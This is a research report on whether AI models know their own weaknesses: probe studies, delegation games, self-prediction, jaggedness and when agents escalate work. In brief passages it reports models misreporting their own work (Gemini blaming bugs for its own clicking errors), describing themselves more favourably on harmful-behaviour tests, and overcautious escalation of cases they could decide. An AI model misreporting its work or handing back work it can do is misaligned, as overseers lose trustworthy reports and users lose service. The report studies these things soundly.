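*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested for privileged self-knowledge by comparing a model's activations with other models' activations on the same questions. The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

To study Llama, for example, they had it answer the questions and marked its answers. They then trained one probe to predict from Llama's activations whether Llama had answered each question correctly, and another to predict the same thing from Gemma's activations as Gemma read the same questions. If Llama's activations contain private information about its success, the first probe should have the higher AUROC.

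On the full sets of questions, probes on a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over probes on other models' activations in predicting its success. Gemma's activations predicted its own success slightly better than other models' activations did, but they were also the best outside predictor of the other models' success. This suggests that Gemma's activations contain more information about the questions in general.

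However, the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. If Gemma's activations reveal whether Gemma knows an answer, the outside probe can use them to predict Llama's success, because Llama usually knows the answer when Gemma does. Any private information in Llama's activations then adds little to the prediction and is hard to detect in an average over all the questions.

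Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions. If they had, the outside probe could have learned to detect when Gemma was right and predict the opposite for Llama, since exactly one of the two models was right on each question.

On these questions, each model's own probe did better than the outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small and closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC of 1. In a later analysis that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's own probe was ahead by 0.034 on one set of trivia questions, closing 6.8% of the gap. Those figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the best outside one. The figures are averages over layers, and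 the advantage was often larger at the best layer. But even with private information, these probes did little better than guessing on the questions where that information would be most useful.

Restricting the test in this way puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because any clue it takes from Gemma's knowledge is now misleading. But this can only happen if Gemma's activations contain something particular to Gemma, so the gap is still evidence that private information exists. Some of the disagreement is also close to chance. Two models that each have an even chance of answering a question correctly will disagree about it half the time, even if their strengths are identical, and no probe can predict that part of the disagreement.

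In mathematics there was no advantage, even on the questions where the models disagreed. This difference from factual questions makes sense, because whether a model remembers a minor painter's birthplace depends on what it retained from training, which an outsider can't see in the question. The difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on its structure, which any capable reader can see. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as one would expect if it came from retrieving memories.

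Qwen-3-32B had a similar small advantage on two of the three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues did not test programming, which draws on both remembered facts and reasoning, so it's unclear which pattern a coding agent would follow.

### The Delegate Game

Private information in a model's activations is useful only if the model acts on it. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) uses the Delegate Game to test whether models do this. The game is based on experiments in which animals can skip a trial when they are unsure. The model never has to state its confidence, so it can't succeed by imitating what people write about being unsure.

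Ackerman first had each model answer the questions alone, to find out which it got right. Each model then played a game in which it saw a record of how often a teammate had answered earlier questions correctly. For each later question, the model chose whether to answer or let the teammate answer, with the goal of maximising the team's score. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should delegate the questions it got wrong alone more often than those it got right.

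A model could also delegate whatever looks hard. Ackerman therefore controlled for the subject, the question's length, its share of non-letter characters and, for the science questions, people's difficulty ratings. For some models, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. He then calculated a partial correlation, which measures how closely the model's decisions match its earlier results after removing the effect of these cues. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly.

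The highest partial correlation across 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3. Many models scored significantly above zero on at least one set, but few did so on all four. More recent and capable models tended to score higher, and this trend was significant on three of the four sets. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 (both from August 2025), did worse than the trend would suggest.

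The scores are low partly because a model's earlier result is an imperfect guide to its uncertainty. When models chose to answer a question in the game, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time. Where the models' probabilities were available, Ackerman also measured how evenly they were spread over the possible answers, a more direct sign of uncertainty. The partial correlation with this measure reached almost 0.5 for the best model.

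Neither figure purely measures privileged self-knowledge, because the controls covered surface cues and difficulty for humans but not how well other models did on the same questions. If a question is hard for all language models in a way the controls miss, delegating it would raise the partial correlation, even though an outsider could also have recommended delegating it.

Visible cues influenced the models' decisions about as much as their own uncertainty did, and often misled the models. Of the cues that significantly predicted delegation, nearly 30% pointed the wrong way. Several models, for instance, delegated more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some models also tended not to delegate. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 ever scored higher with its teammate than the better of the two would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of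 questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman's second experiment tested whether a model can predict what it would answer. The model sees a question from the first round and is told that its previous answer was wrong, without being shown that answer. If it can predict what it would have answered, it should now give a different answer. For comparison, the model is also tested with a message saying only that the answer was lost. GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, and neither random guessing nor the other simple strategies he tested could explain the pattern. But even the best models changed only about half as many answers as they should have.

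### What models state about themselves

If a model could identify which kinds of work it does badly, a company could send that work elsewhere. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested this ability in 33 models that can process images, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each model saw two examples of a kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, and predicted how many of 100 similar questions it would get right.

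Using the open models' predictions to pick the harder of two kinds of task gave the right answer in 52% of cases, close to guessing. Using the other models' average accuracy gave the right answer in 94%. The open models therefore lacked even a general sense of task difficulty, which could have substituted for self-knowledge. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, predicted about 80% accuracy on both judging spatial relations and visual mathematics, but achieved 88% on the first and 52% on the second. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted 86% accuracy overall and achieved 87%, but it expected to do worst at finding small details in large images, where it was right 94% of the time.

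The probabilities that models gave to their own answers were a better guide to their particular strengths than the predictions they made beforehand. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the probability it gave to its answers. They then checked whether this average was higher on the kinds of question where the model did better than the other models' results would suggest. The partial correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the earlier predictions, which was not reliably different from zero. An agent that isn't sure whether it can do a kind of task may therefore learn more from trying a few examples than from thinking about its own abilities.

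The same problem affects models' predictions of their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to predict how often they would do things like answer correctly in different subjects, lie under pressure or give up a correct answer when a user objects. They compared the predicted and measured rates under different conditions across nine tests.

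| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked the same about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were no better a guide to its behaviour than its predictions about AI agents in general, and they were a worse guide than other models' predictions about themselves. When asked about themselves, the models seem to mostly describe a typical AI assistant. On tests of harmful behaviour, they also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general. The three strongest models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge over the smaller ones.

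These averages mix tests on which the models differ greatly with tests on which they hardly differ. For accuracy across school and university subjects, only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the individual model. The models had almost nothing distinctive about themselves to know there, so their failure to know it is weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge. Models differ more on single questions, as Ashuach and colleagues found, but many of those differences average out over a whole subject. On tests of how agents follow a company's rules, up to 97% of the variation was specific to the model, and the models still described themselves poorly.

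Models' explanations of single answers may contain more private information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its answer helped predict its behaviour better than an explanation by a different model, even a stronger one, that had given the same answer. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage when it trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict what would change their own answers and each other's. The two papers used different methods, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but neither gives a strong reason to trust a model's account of itself over a good outside record.

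*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a model introspects only if it has private information and also represents its own internal states as such, instead of merely being influenced by them. Only the accuracy of the estimate matters for deciding when to hand over work, so this second requirement can be set aside.

### Separating self-knowledge from skill

Even a model with no private information has some evidence about each answer. The quality of that evidence depends on the model's skill at the task, so AUROC partly measures skill. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend a correction from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people make uncertain judgements.

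Suppose a model has to decide whether someone has deleted the word "the" from a sentence. In the theory, each sentence gives the model an amount of evidence *x*. For intact sentences, *x* follows a bell curve around a low average, and for altered ones it follows a bell curve of the same width around a higher average. The model answers "altered" when *x* is above a cut-off. The measure of skill, called d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

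d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. If the rates are 84% and 16%, z gives about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2.

A model that uses all its evidence will be confident when *x* is far from the cut-off and unsure when it is close. If the cut-off is halfway between the averages, such a model would answer 69% of the sentences correctly and have an AUROC of 0.66 at a d′ of 1, compared with 84% and 0.80 at a d′ of 2. Both models use all their evidence, but the weaker one has a lower AUROC because more of its evidence lies near the cut-off, where right and wrong answers look alike.

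Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a model has a d′ of 2 but its confidence has an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-d′ is about 1. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by d′, or about 0.5 in this case. A ratio of 1 would mean that the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers.

Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on deleted words and two other tasks: judging whether a text was positive or negative, and whether a sentence came from speech or writing. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the models used most but not all of their evidence. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but the M-ratio did not. The two measures can also rank results in opposite orders. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech and writing than DeepSeek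 had on positive and negative texts, but a lower AUROC, because it was less skilled at its task.

The M-ratio corrects for skill, but it does not show whether the model is using information that only it has. An outsider reading the same sentence might judge the model's answers just as accurately. A convincing test of self-knowledge would have to control for both skill and the difficulty that an outsider could also see.

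Meta-d′ is also hard to apply to most of the work discussed in this report, because it needs a choice between two options. For open questions, researchers sometimes treat "right" and "wrong" as the two options, but *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) explains that d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of results, so their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. The paper instead measures what share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct is removed by knowing the model's confidence. By this measure, Agent A from the first section, which gave every fault 50%, scores 0, and Agent B, which ranked its faults perfectly, scores 1.

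For four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the share on one set of trivia questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2 to 0.30 for Llama-3 Base. An earlier version of the paper reported that confidence was more informative in less accurate models. Cacioli withdrew this claim after finding that his automatic marking had missed 53% of one model's correct answers, mainly because it did not recognise them inside longer sentences. Marking errors can therefore look like differences in self-knowledge.

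A model with more informative confidence can still be the worse choice overall. When each model kept only the more confident half of its answers, Llama-3 Base's accuracy rose 26 points, from 48% to 74%, while Gemma-2's rose 17 points, from 63% to 80%.

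## Uneven abilities and why some weak spots are hard to notice

Someone who can solve hard equations can nearly always count the mugs in a photograph, but an AI system that can solve the same equations may miscount the mugs. AI systems' abilities can be uneven even across tasks that look similarly hard to people, which is called jaggedness. This makes it difficult for a system to judge its own competence, because how hard a task looks is a poor guide to whether the system will fail at it.

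Whether a model's abilities count as jagged depends on how they compare with people's. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, point out that people have uneven skills too, so they would call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses followed the usual human pattern. They trace the idea back to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers found some high-level reasoning easier than basic perception.

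### The consultants' experiment

The word "jagged" comes from an experiment at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) described a "jagged technological frontier" between tasks where AI helps people and similar-looking tasks where it makes their work worse. The figures below are from the version published in *Organization Science* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026).

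The experiment involved 758 of the firm's consultants. About half developed an idea for a new shoe in 18 steps, which included brainstorming, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The others studied a company's sales figures and interviews with its staff, then recommended the brand they thought had the most potential for growth. Within each half, the researchers randomly gave some consultants GPT-4, some GPT-4 with a guide to using it, and the rest no AI.

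The shoe project was well within GPT-4's abilities. Consultants with access to GPT-4 completed 12% more of the steps and worked 25% faster, and human graders scored their answers about 32% higher.

The researchers designed the brand problem so that consultants could solve it but GPT-4 would get it wrong unless heavily guided. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed which brand was right. Consultants without AI picked the right brand 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 did so 70.6% of the time, and those with GPT-4 and the guide 60%, although the difference between the last two figures may be due to chance.

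These errors were hard to notice in the consultants' written recommendations. Graders who had not been given the right answer scored each recommendation for clarity and persuasiveness. They gave higher scores to the ones written with GPT-4, even among those that recommended the wrong brand.

The experiment shows that skilled people working in their own field could miss GPT-4's failures. The researchers chose the brand problem because GPT-4 struggled with it, so the experiment can't show how common such failures were even in 2023. GPT-4 is also long out of date now.

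### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers behind that experiment, has since tried Claude Fable 5.2 on several large projects. In one, it turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console with six games on its first attempt, with no public instructions that he knew of. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that the model's weaknesses are now in taste and judgement rather than simple errors or invented facts.

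For example, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also wrote confident readings of poems without considering what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but it hadn't noticed any of them itself. Mollick adds that he may have been partly at fault for not specifying what he wanted.

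AI models still make some simple errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. All five scored 100% on the most lenient measure, which requires only one success in several tries, but they averaged 85.8% on the strictest, which requires success on every repeat and variant. GPT-6.2 Astra did best on the strictest measure, with 92.4%, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

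Across the 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. The error rates are probably higher than a user would see on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five slightly older models had failed. The best models can evidently do all these kinds of task, but not every time.

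Lists of AI weaknesses can go out of date quickly. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) estimated the abilities of six models from about 19,500 questions. The models were strongest in factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and weakest in planning actions and in reasoning about objects. The weakness in planning has probably shrunk, because the strongest of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was already far ahead of the others in planning, and projects like Mollick's need a lot of it. Visual perception is still a weakness, although a much milder one than in the models of 2024.

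### Gans's model of jagged intelligence

Prunty and colleagues argue that a weaker system whose failures follow a pattern can be more useful than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably, because users know which tasks not to give it. Gans (2026) models this problem mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. The name comes from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase "jagged intelligence".

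In the model, tasks are points on a line, with similar tasks close together, and each task's correct answer is a number. Neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers, but the answers wander unpredictably along the line, and the difference between two of them has a variance equal to the distance between the tasks. The AI knows the exact answers at some randomly scattered points. Between them, it estimates by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. For a task at *x*, between known points at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error is

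(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. In a gap of length 2, it peaks at 1 × 1 / 2, or 0.5. In a gap of length 8, it peaks at 4 × 4 / 8, or 2. The average error over a whole gap is one-sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the line to a bridge, with the known points as pylons. Suppose half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans. The span under her feet therefore averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. In the same way, a benchmark that gives every gap the same number of tests makes an AI look more reliable than its users will find it. When the known points are scattered at random, a typical task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap.

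A user who can't see the pylons has to accept or refuse the whole bridge. If she can tolerate an average of 6 metres, she should refuse it, even though she loses the short spans too. If she could see the pylons, she would cross the short spans and avoid the long ones, so the AI would always be of some value to her. Users can learn where the gaps are by checking results, but this is slow when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks or when tasks differ in many ways.

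Gans writes about human users, but an AI deciding which tasks to keep has the same problem. If it knows only its average reliability, it must keep all of them or none. Gans's model makes the problem easier than it is in practice, because its tasks have a fixed order and an AI that could see its known points could measure how far a new task is from them. For a real language model, it isn't obvious which tasks are close to each other.

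### Whether jaggedness will last

In Gans's model, making an AI larger or training it more adds known points. Doubling their number on the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but walkers still spend 80% of their time on the longer ones. Gans concludes that scaling makes a system more reliable but not more even in relative terms. This result depends on his assumption that the new points also fall at random. Even if the relative unevenness remains, it may stop mattering, because the user who tolerates 6 metres can now cross every span.

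Developers could also target the longest gaps. Adding a pylon in the middle of an 8-metre gap reduces the error users experience by 16 times as much as adding one in the middle of a 2-metre gap. But both additions raise the score equally on a benchmark that tests each gap equally, so developers working towards that benchmark have no reason to fix the longest gap first.

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, the policy researcher Helen Toner gives practical reasons why jaggedness may last. Developers can train a model intensively on mathematics and code because a computer can check the answers, but nobody has a quick way to score a business strategy. Some work also depends on information that is hard to put into a prompt. A code base is already text, whereas a university finance officer has to know which guidance is out of date and who to call about an exception. Other work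 requires physical presence or exposes the AI to people trying to trick it.

Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all tasks, but she argues that abilities may arrive at very different times and that the order matters. She describes an opposing view that the gaps will close once AI can do AI research, because it can then work on whatever it is still bad at. As an extreme example, she cites a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a single line rises from a preschooler through a bright high-school student to an automated AI researcher.

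Morris and colleagues propose a way to measure the trend. They express a model's score on each test as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, and calculate the spread of these numbers, called the jaggedness index. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47 above the average on the same tests, which gives an index of 0.91.

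The index probably fell partly because the mathematics test was too easy to measure further progress. Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.25 out of 15, and a perfect score would be only 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The example also uses only two tests, and Morris and colleagues offer it to illustrate the method, so it may not show that abilities are rapidly becoming more even.

Both sides can find support in the results from late 2026. Models have improved at nearly everything, including tasks that nobody seems to have targeted. But the weaknesses Mollick noticed, in taste and judgement, are in work that is hard to score automatically, which is consistent with Toner's first reason.

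### Why a subject average is not enough

Suppose a model succeeds at 90 out of 100 tasks in some subject, and its ten failures have nothing obvious in common. If its confidence is based only on this average, it gives every task 90%. With the 75% threshold from the login example, it keeps all 100 tasks and fails ten of them without warning. Raising the threshold to 95% makes it hand over all 100. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC within the subject is 0.5.

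If all ten failures were instead among 20 tasks of one recognisable kind, more detailed self-knowledge would help. The model could give those 20 tasks 50% confidence and the rest 100%. It would then hand over the 20, including ten it could have done, and make no mistakes on the 80 it kept. The subject average is 90% in both cases, so it can't show which case applies.

*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) examines how much success varies within a subject, using 31 tables of data from fields such as medicine, finance and transport. A model read one row of a table, which might describe a patient or a flight, and estimated the probability of a fact the researchers had left out. The researchers created 316 prediction tasks by leaving out different columns.

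They scored each task by AUROC, which measures how well the model's predictions separated rows where the fact was true from rows where it was false. In many tables, GPT-4o-mini scored above 0.9 on one column and below 0.5 on another. 81% of the variation in its scores was between columns of the same table, rather than between tables. Checking that the model was good at predicting several facts about a group of patients would therefore give little assurance about the next fact.

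Some of this variation doesn't reflect the model's skill, because some facts are hard for anyone to predict from the rest of the row. Ren and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each score by that of a conventional program trained on the data. The share of variation explained by differences between tables then rose to 53%. So the model was better at some subjects than others, but nearly half of the variation in its relative skill was still within subjects.

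The researchers also described each task to the models and asked them to rate how well they would do. The smaller models' ratings had almost no relation to their results, while GPT-4o's had some. The spread of a model's predictions across rows was a better guide to its performance, since a model that gave nearly every row the same probability usually did badly. This spread accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's scores on the 31 main tasks, and 27% for Llama-3.1-8B. Kim and Moon likewise found in image tests that trying a few examples was more informative than asking a model about itself.

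All four models that Ren and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o was the strongest and rated its own abilities most accurately, so newer models might do better. But in Kim and Moon's tests, even GPT-6.1 Terra misjudged which kind of task it was worst at.

### Whether judging work takes the same skill as doing it

A model could still catch scattered failures by checking each piece of work. But if checking work takes the same skill as doing it, the model will be bad at checking the tasks it does badly.

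The best-known evidence for this idea comes from people. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested students on humour, logic and grammar and asked them how they ranked against their peers. On average, the lowest-scoring quarter were at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. This pattern is now known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who don't know the rules of grammar also can't recognise a grammatical mistake.

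Much of this pattern, in which the weakest people misjudge themselves most, would appear even if everyone estimated their rank by the same flawed rule. Suppose people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and ten extra points of true rank raise a person's estimate by only three. The lowest quarter, whose average rank is 12.5, would then estimate about 54, or 41 points too high. The top quarter, whose average rank is 87.5, would estimate about 76, or 11 points too low.

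Luck in the test adds to this. The lowest quarter includes some people who were unlucky with the questions, and their estimates may describe their usual ability better than their scores do. Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Krueger and Mueller raised this objection in 2002. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) compared 929 people's intelligence scores with their own estimates, using methods meant to avoid the problem, and found little sign of the effect.

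Other results from the 1999 paper are harder to explain in this way. The students with the lowest grammar scores graded other people's tests less accurately than the best students did. After a short course in logic, low scorers became better at telling which of their earlier answers were right. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) repeated the grammar and logic tests with several thousand people and also concluded that low scorers were worse at recognising their own correct answers. Skill therefore seems to help people judge their work, but less than the gap between the 12th and 62nd percentiles suggests. The signal detection theory in the previous section predicts something similar for models, since a less skilled model has a lower AUROC even if it uses all its evidence.

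Some failures, however, are obvious without any skill. Someone who has never written a program can see that one crashes when it starts, and someone who can't solve a sudoku can see that a finished grid has two 7s in the same row. An agent that can run its code therefore has a source of evidence that doesn't depend on how well it programs. The evidence is incomplete, because a patch can run without errors and still do the wrong thing.

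An AI agent can also notice a failure without recognising its cause. Toner describes a project in which AI agents competed to sell merchandise online. Gemini reported that the shop's "publish" button was unresponsive and attributed this and other problems to technical bugs. One bug was real, but the other problems occurred because Gemini had failed to click in the right place. An agent that makes this mistake may ask someone to repair the website instead of asking them to take over the clicking.

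AI systems can also fail to notice flaws in their work that they are able to fix. Fable 5.2 made Auden's course more engaging when asked, but it hadn't recognised that its first version was dull.

### Weak spots that are likely to stay hidden

A system has a good chance of noticing a weakness that causes a visible breakdown, or one that affects a whole recognisable kind of task on which it has a record of results. It may also notice errors that come and go. The best models could solve the kinds of easy question in Humanity's First Exam, but not every time. A model that answered the same question several times would therefore sometimes get different answers, which is a sign that it may be wrong.

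Repeated errors are much harder to catch if the check relies on the same faulty perception or missing knowledge as the work. A model that consistently mistakes a steaming mug for a cold one will probably make the same mistake when it checks its count. Similarly, the wrong brand recommendations were clear and persuasive, and only someone who had understood the relevant details in the interviews could see what was wrong.

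Such errors are especially likely to go unnoticed in subjects where the system is usually right, because it has little reason to check closely. They can also last for years if the results arrive late or nobody records them, as when a company chooses a strategy that works less well than one it never tried.

Training may make this worse. Weaknesses that developers can test for automatically are the easiest to remove, and also the easiest for a system to notice for itself. The remaining weaknesses will tend to be in work that is hard to check, so a system may have fewer weak spots than its predecessor but notice a smaller share of them.

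## Turning self-knowledge into a decision to hand over

An agent that notices a weakness still has to decide what to do about it. It may estimate a 40% chance of repairing the login fault and try anyway, or estimate a 90% chance and still pass the fault to an engineer. In the contract experiment, most bad decisions came from bad estimates. But some models in Ackerman's Delegate Game tended to answer questions themselves instead of delegating them, and reasoning models in AbstentionBench often wrote down doubts and then answered anyway.

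When an agent hands over work it should have kept, the person who receives it can't tell from the decision alone whether the agent was too cautious or underrated its ability. Suppose two agents each have a 90% chance of repairing a fault, and the right threshold for trying is 75%. One agent estimates its chance correctly but tries only when that chance is above 95%. The other uses the right threshold but estimates its chance at 60%. Both hand over the fault when they should have tried to repair it.

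### The threshold hidden in each model

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) separated these two causes by telling models how accurate their predictions were likely to be. Using records of real decisions, they asked each model to predict whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether reviewers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic, or which of two films a viewer rated higher. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate the case to a person.

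The prompt included a hint from a simple statistical program, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. A model that follows this hint should be right about 91% of the time. The researchers varied the accuracy of the hints to see how the escalation rate changed with the chance of being right. They then fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of its cases, which they call its implicit threshold. For example, a model that escalates 70% of cases at an accuracy of 60% and 30% at an accuracy of 90% has an implicit threshold of 75%.

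All eight models escalated less when the hint was more accurate, but their thresholds were very different.

| Model family | Implicit thresholds |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 56% (9B), 81% (397B) |
| GPT-5 | 91% (nano), 53% (mini) |
| Llama | 92% (4 Maverick), over 100% (3.3 70B) |
| Mistral | 85% (Small 24B), over 100% (Mixtral 8x7B) |

A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. The line is only a rough summary because some models' escalation rates rose and fell irregularly as accuracy increased.

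Caution did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, since the prompt didn't specify the consequences of a mistake or an escalation. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could be unpleasantly surprised. In cases where the model had an 80% chance of being right, GPT-5-nano would send most to the company's staff, while GPT-5-mini would decide most itself.

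### Self-estimates that are right only on average

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If the model in the example above now escalates 30% of its cases, it is behaving as if it were right 90% of the time, so the researchers take 90% as its self-estimate.

By this method, the models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, although their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The researchers also divided the cases into groups, such as applicants with high credit scores, and compared each model's self-estimate with its accuracy in each group. The models were overconfident in 66% of these comparisons.

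GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with an average self-estimate of 80% and an accuracy of 78%. But it underrated itself by 38 percentage points on one group of loan applications and overrated itself by 27 points on one group of Wikipedia comments. These errors cancelled out in the average, but in use the model would send people loan applications it could have judged and make bad decisions about comments.

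The method assumes that a model decides the same way with and without the hint. A model that becomes more cautious whenever information is missing would seem to underrate itself, even if it judged its ability accurately. So the self-estimates describe how the models behaved, and may differ from the percentages they would give if asked.

Self-estimates and thresholds were largely unrelated. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, at 97%, but one of the most cautious thresholds. A high threshold can offset overconfidence, as it would for the login agent. A developer who corrected only the overconfidence could therefore make a model hand over work it should keep.

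### Stating the costs and training on them

The simplest way to change a model's threshold is to tell it the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that acting on a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which gives the same 75% threshold as the login example. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table gives the share of cases in which each model made the choice that matches a 75% threshold. The models had the hint throughout.

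| Conditions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B needed both reasoning and information about costs. It hardly used the cost information without reasoning. When it reasoned but wasn't told the costs, its predictions improved but it escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and did best with both, but it still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained every number it needed.

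The researchers got much better results by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B, which means training it further on examples. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by how many times worse a mistake was than escalating, and escalate if the result was above 1. If accuracy is 91% and a mistake is four times as bad as escalating, the result is 4 × 9%, or 0.36, so the model should act. The fine-tuned model made the right choice almost every time. It had learned a general procedure, since it also did this on the film ratings, which the researchers had left out of the training.

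However, the procedure needs an accuracy figure, which the hint supplied. When the researchers removed the hint from the hotel and loan cases, the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% figure overstates the model's ability. The tests used six cost ratios from 2 to 50, which give thresholds from 50% to 98%. A model that assumes its accuracy is about 80% will always act at a ratio of 2 and always escalate at 8 or more, which is right in most cases. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends much more on the real accuracy, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had greatly improved the model's control without improving its monitoring.

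### Mixed tasks and hidden skills

Nobody can tell an agent its accuracy on each new task, but a company could test it on many kinds of work beforehand. The company could then show the agent its scores, or let a separate program use them to decide which work the agent keeps. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) compared these options as part of a larger benchmark. The benchmark covers 16 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, including DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several versions of Llama 3. It starts with 5,000 questions in eight subjects, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding.

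Scores like these are most useful if a model can apply them to tasks that involve more than one subject. Wang therefore wrote 112 tasks that each needed two skills, and asked the models how likely they were to succeed. Every model's average confidence was above 73%, but none succeeded on more than 54% of the tasks. The gap between confidence and results was much larger than on single-subject questions.

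A model can judge each of its skills correctly and still be overconfident about a task that combines them. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time in each of two subjects has about a 49% chance of getting both parts of a mixed task right, if its errors are unrelated. If it estimates 70% for the whole task, it is overconfident by 21 points.

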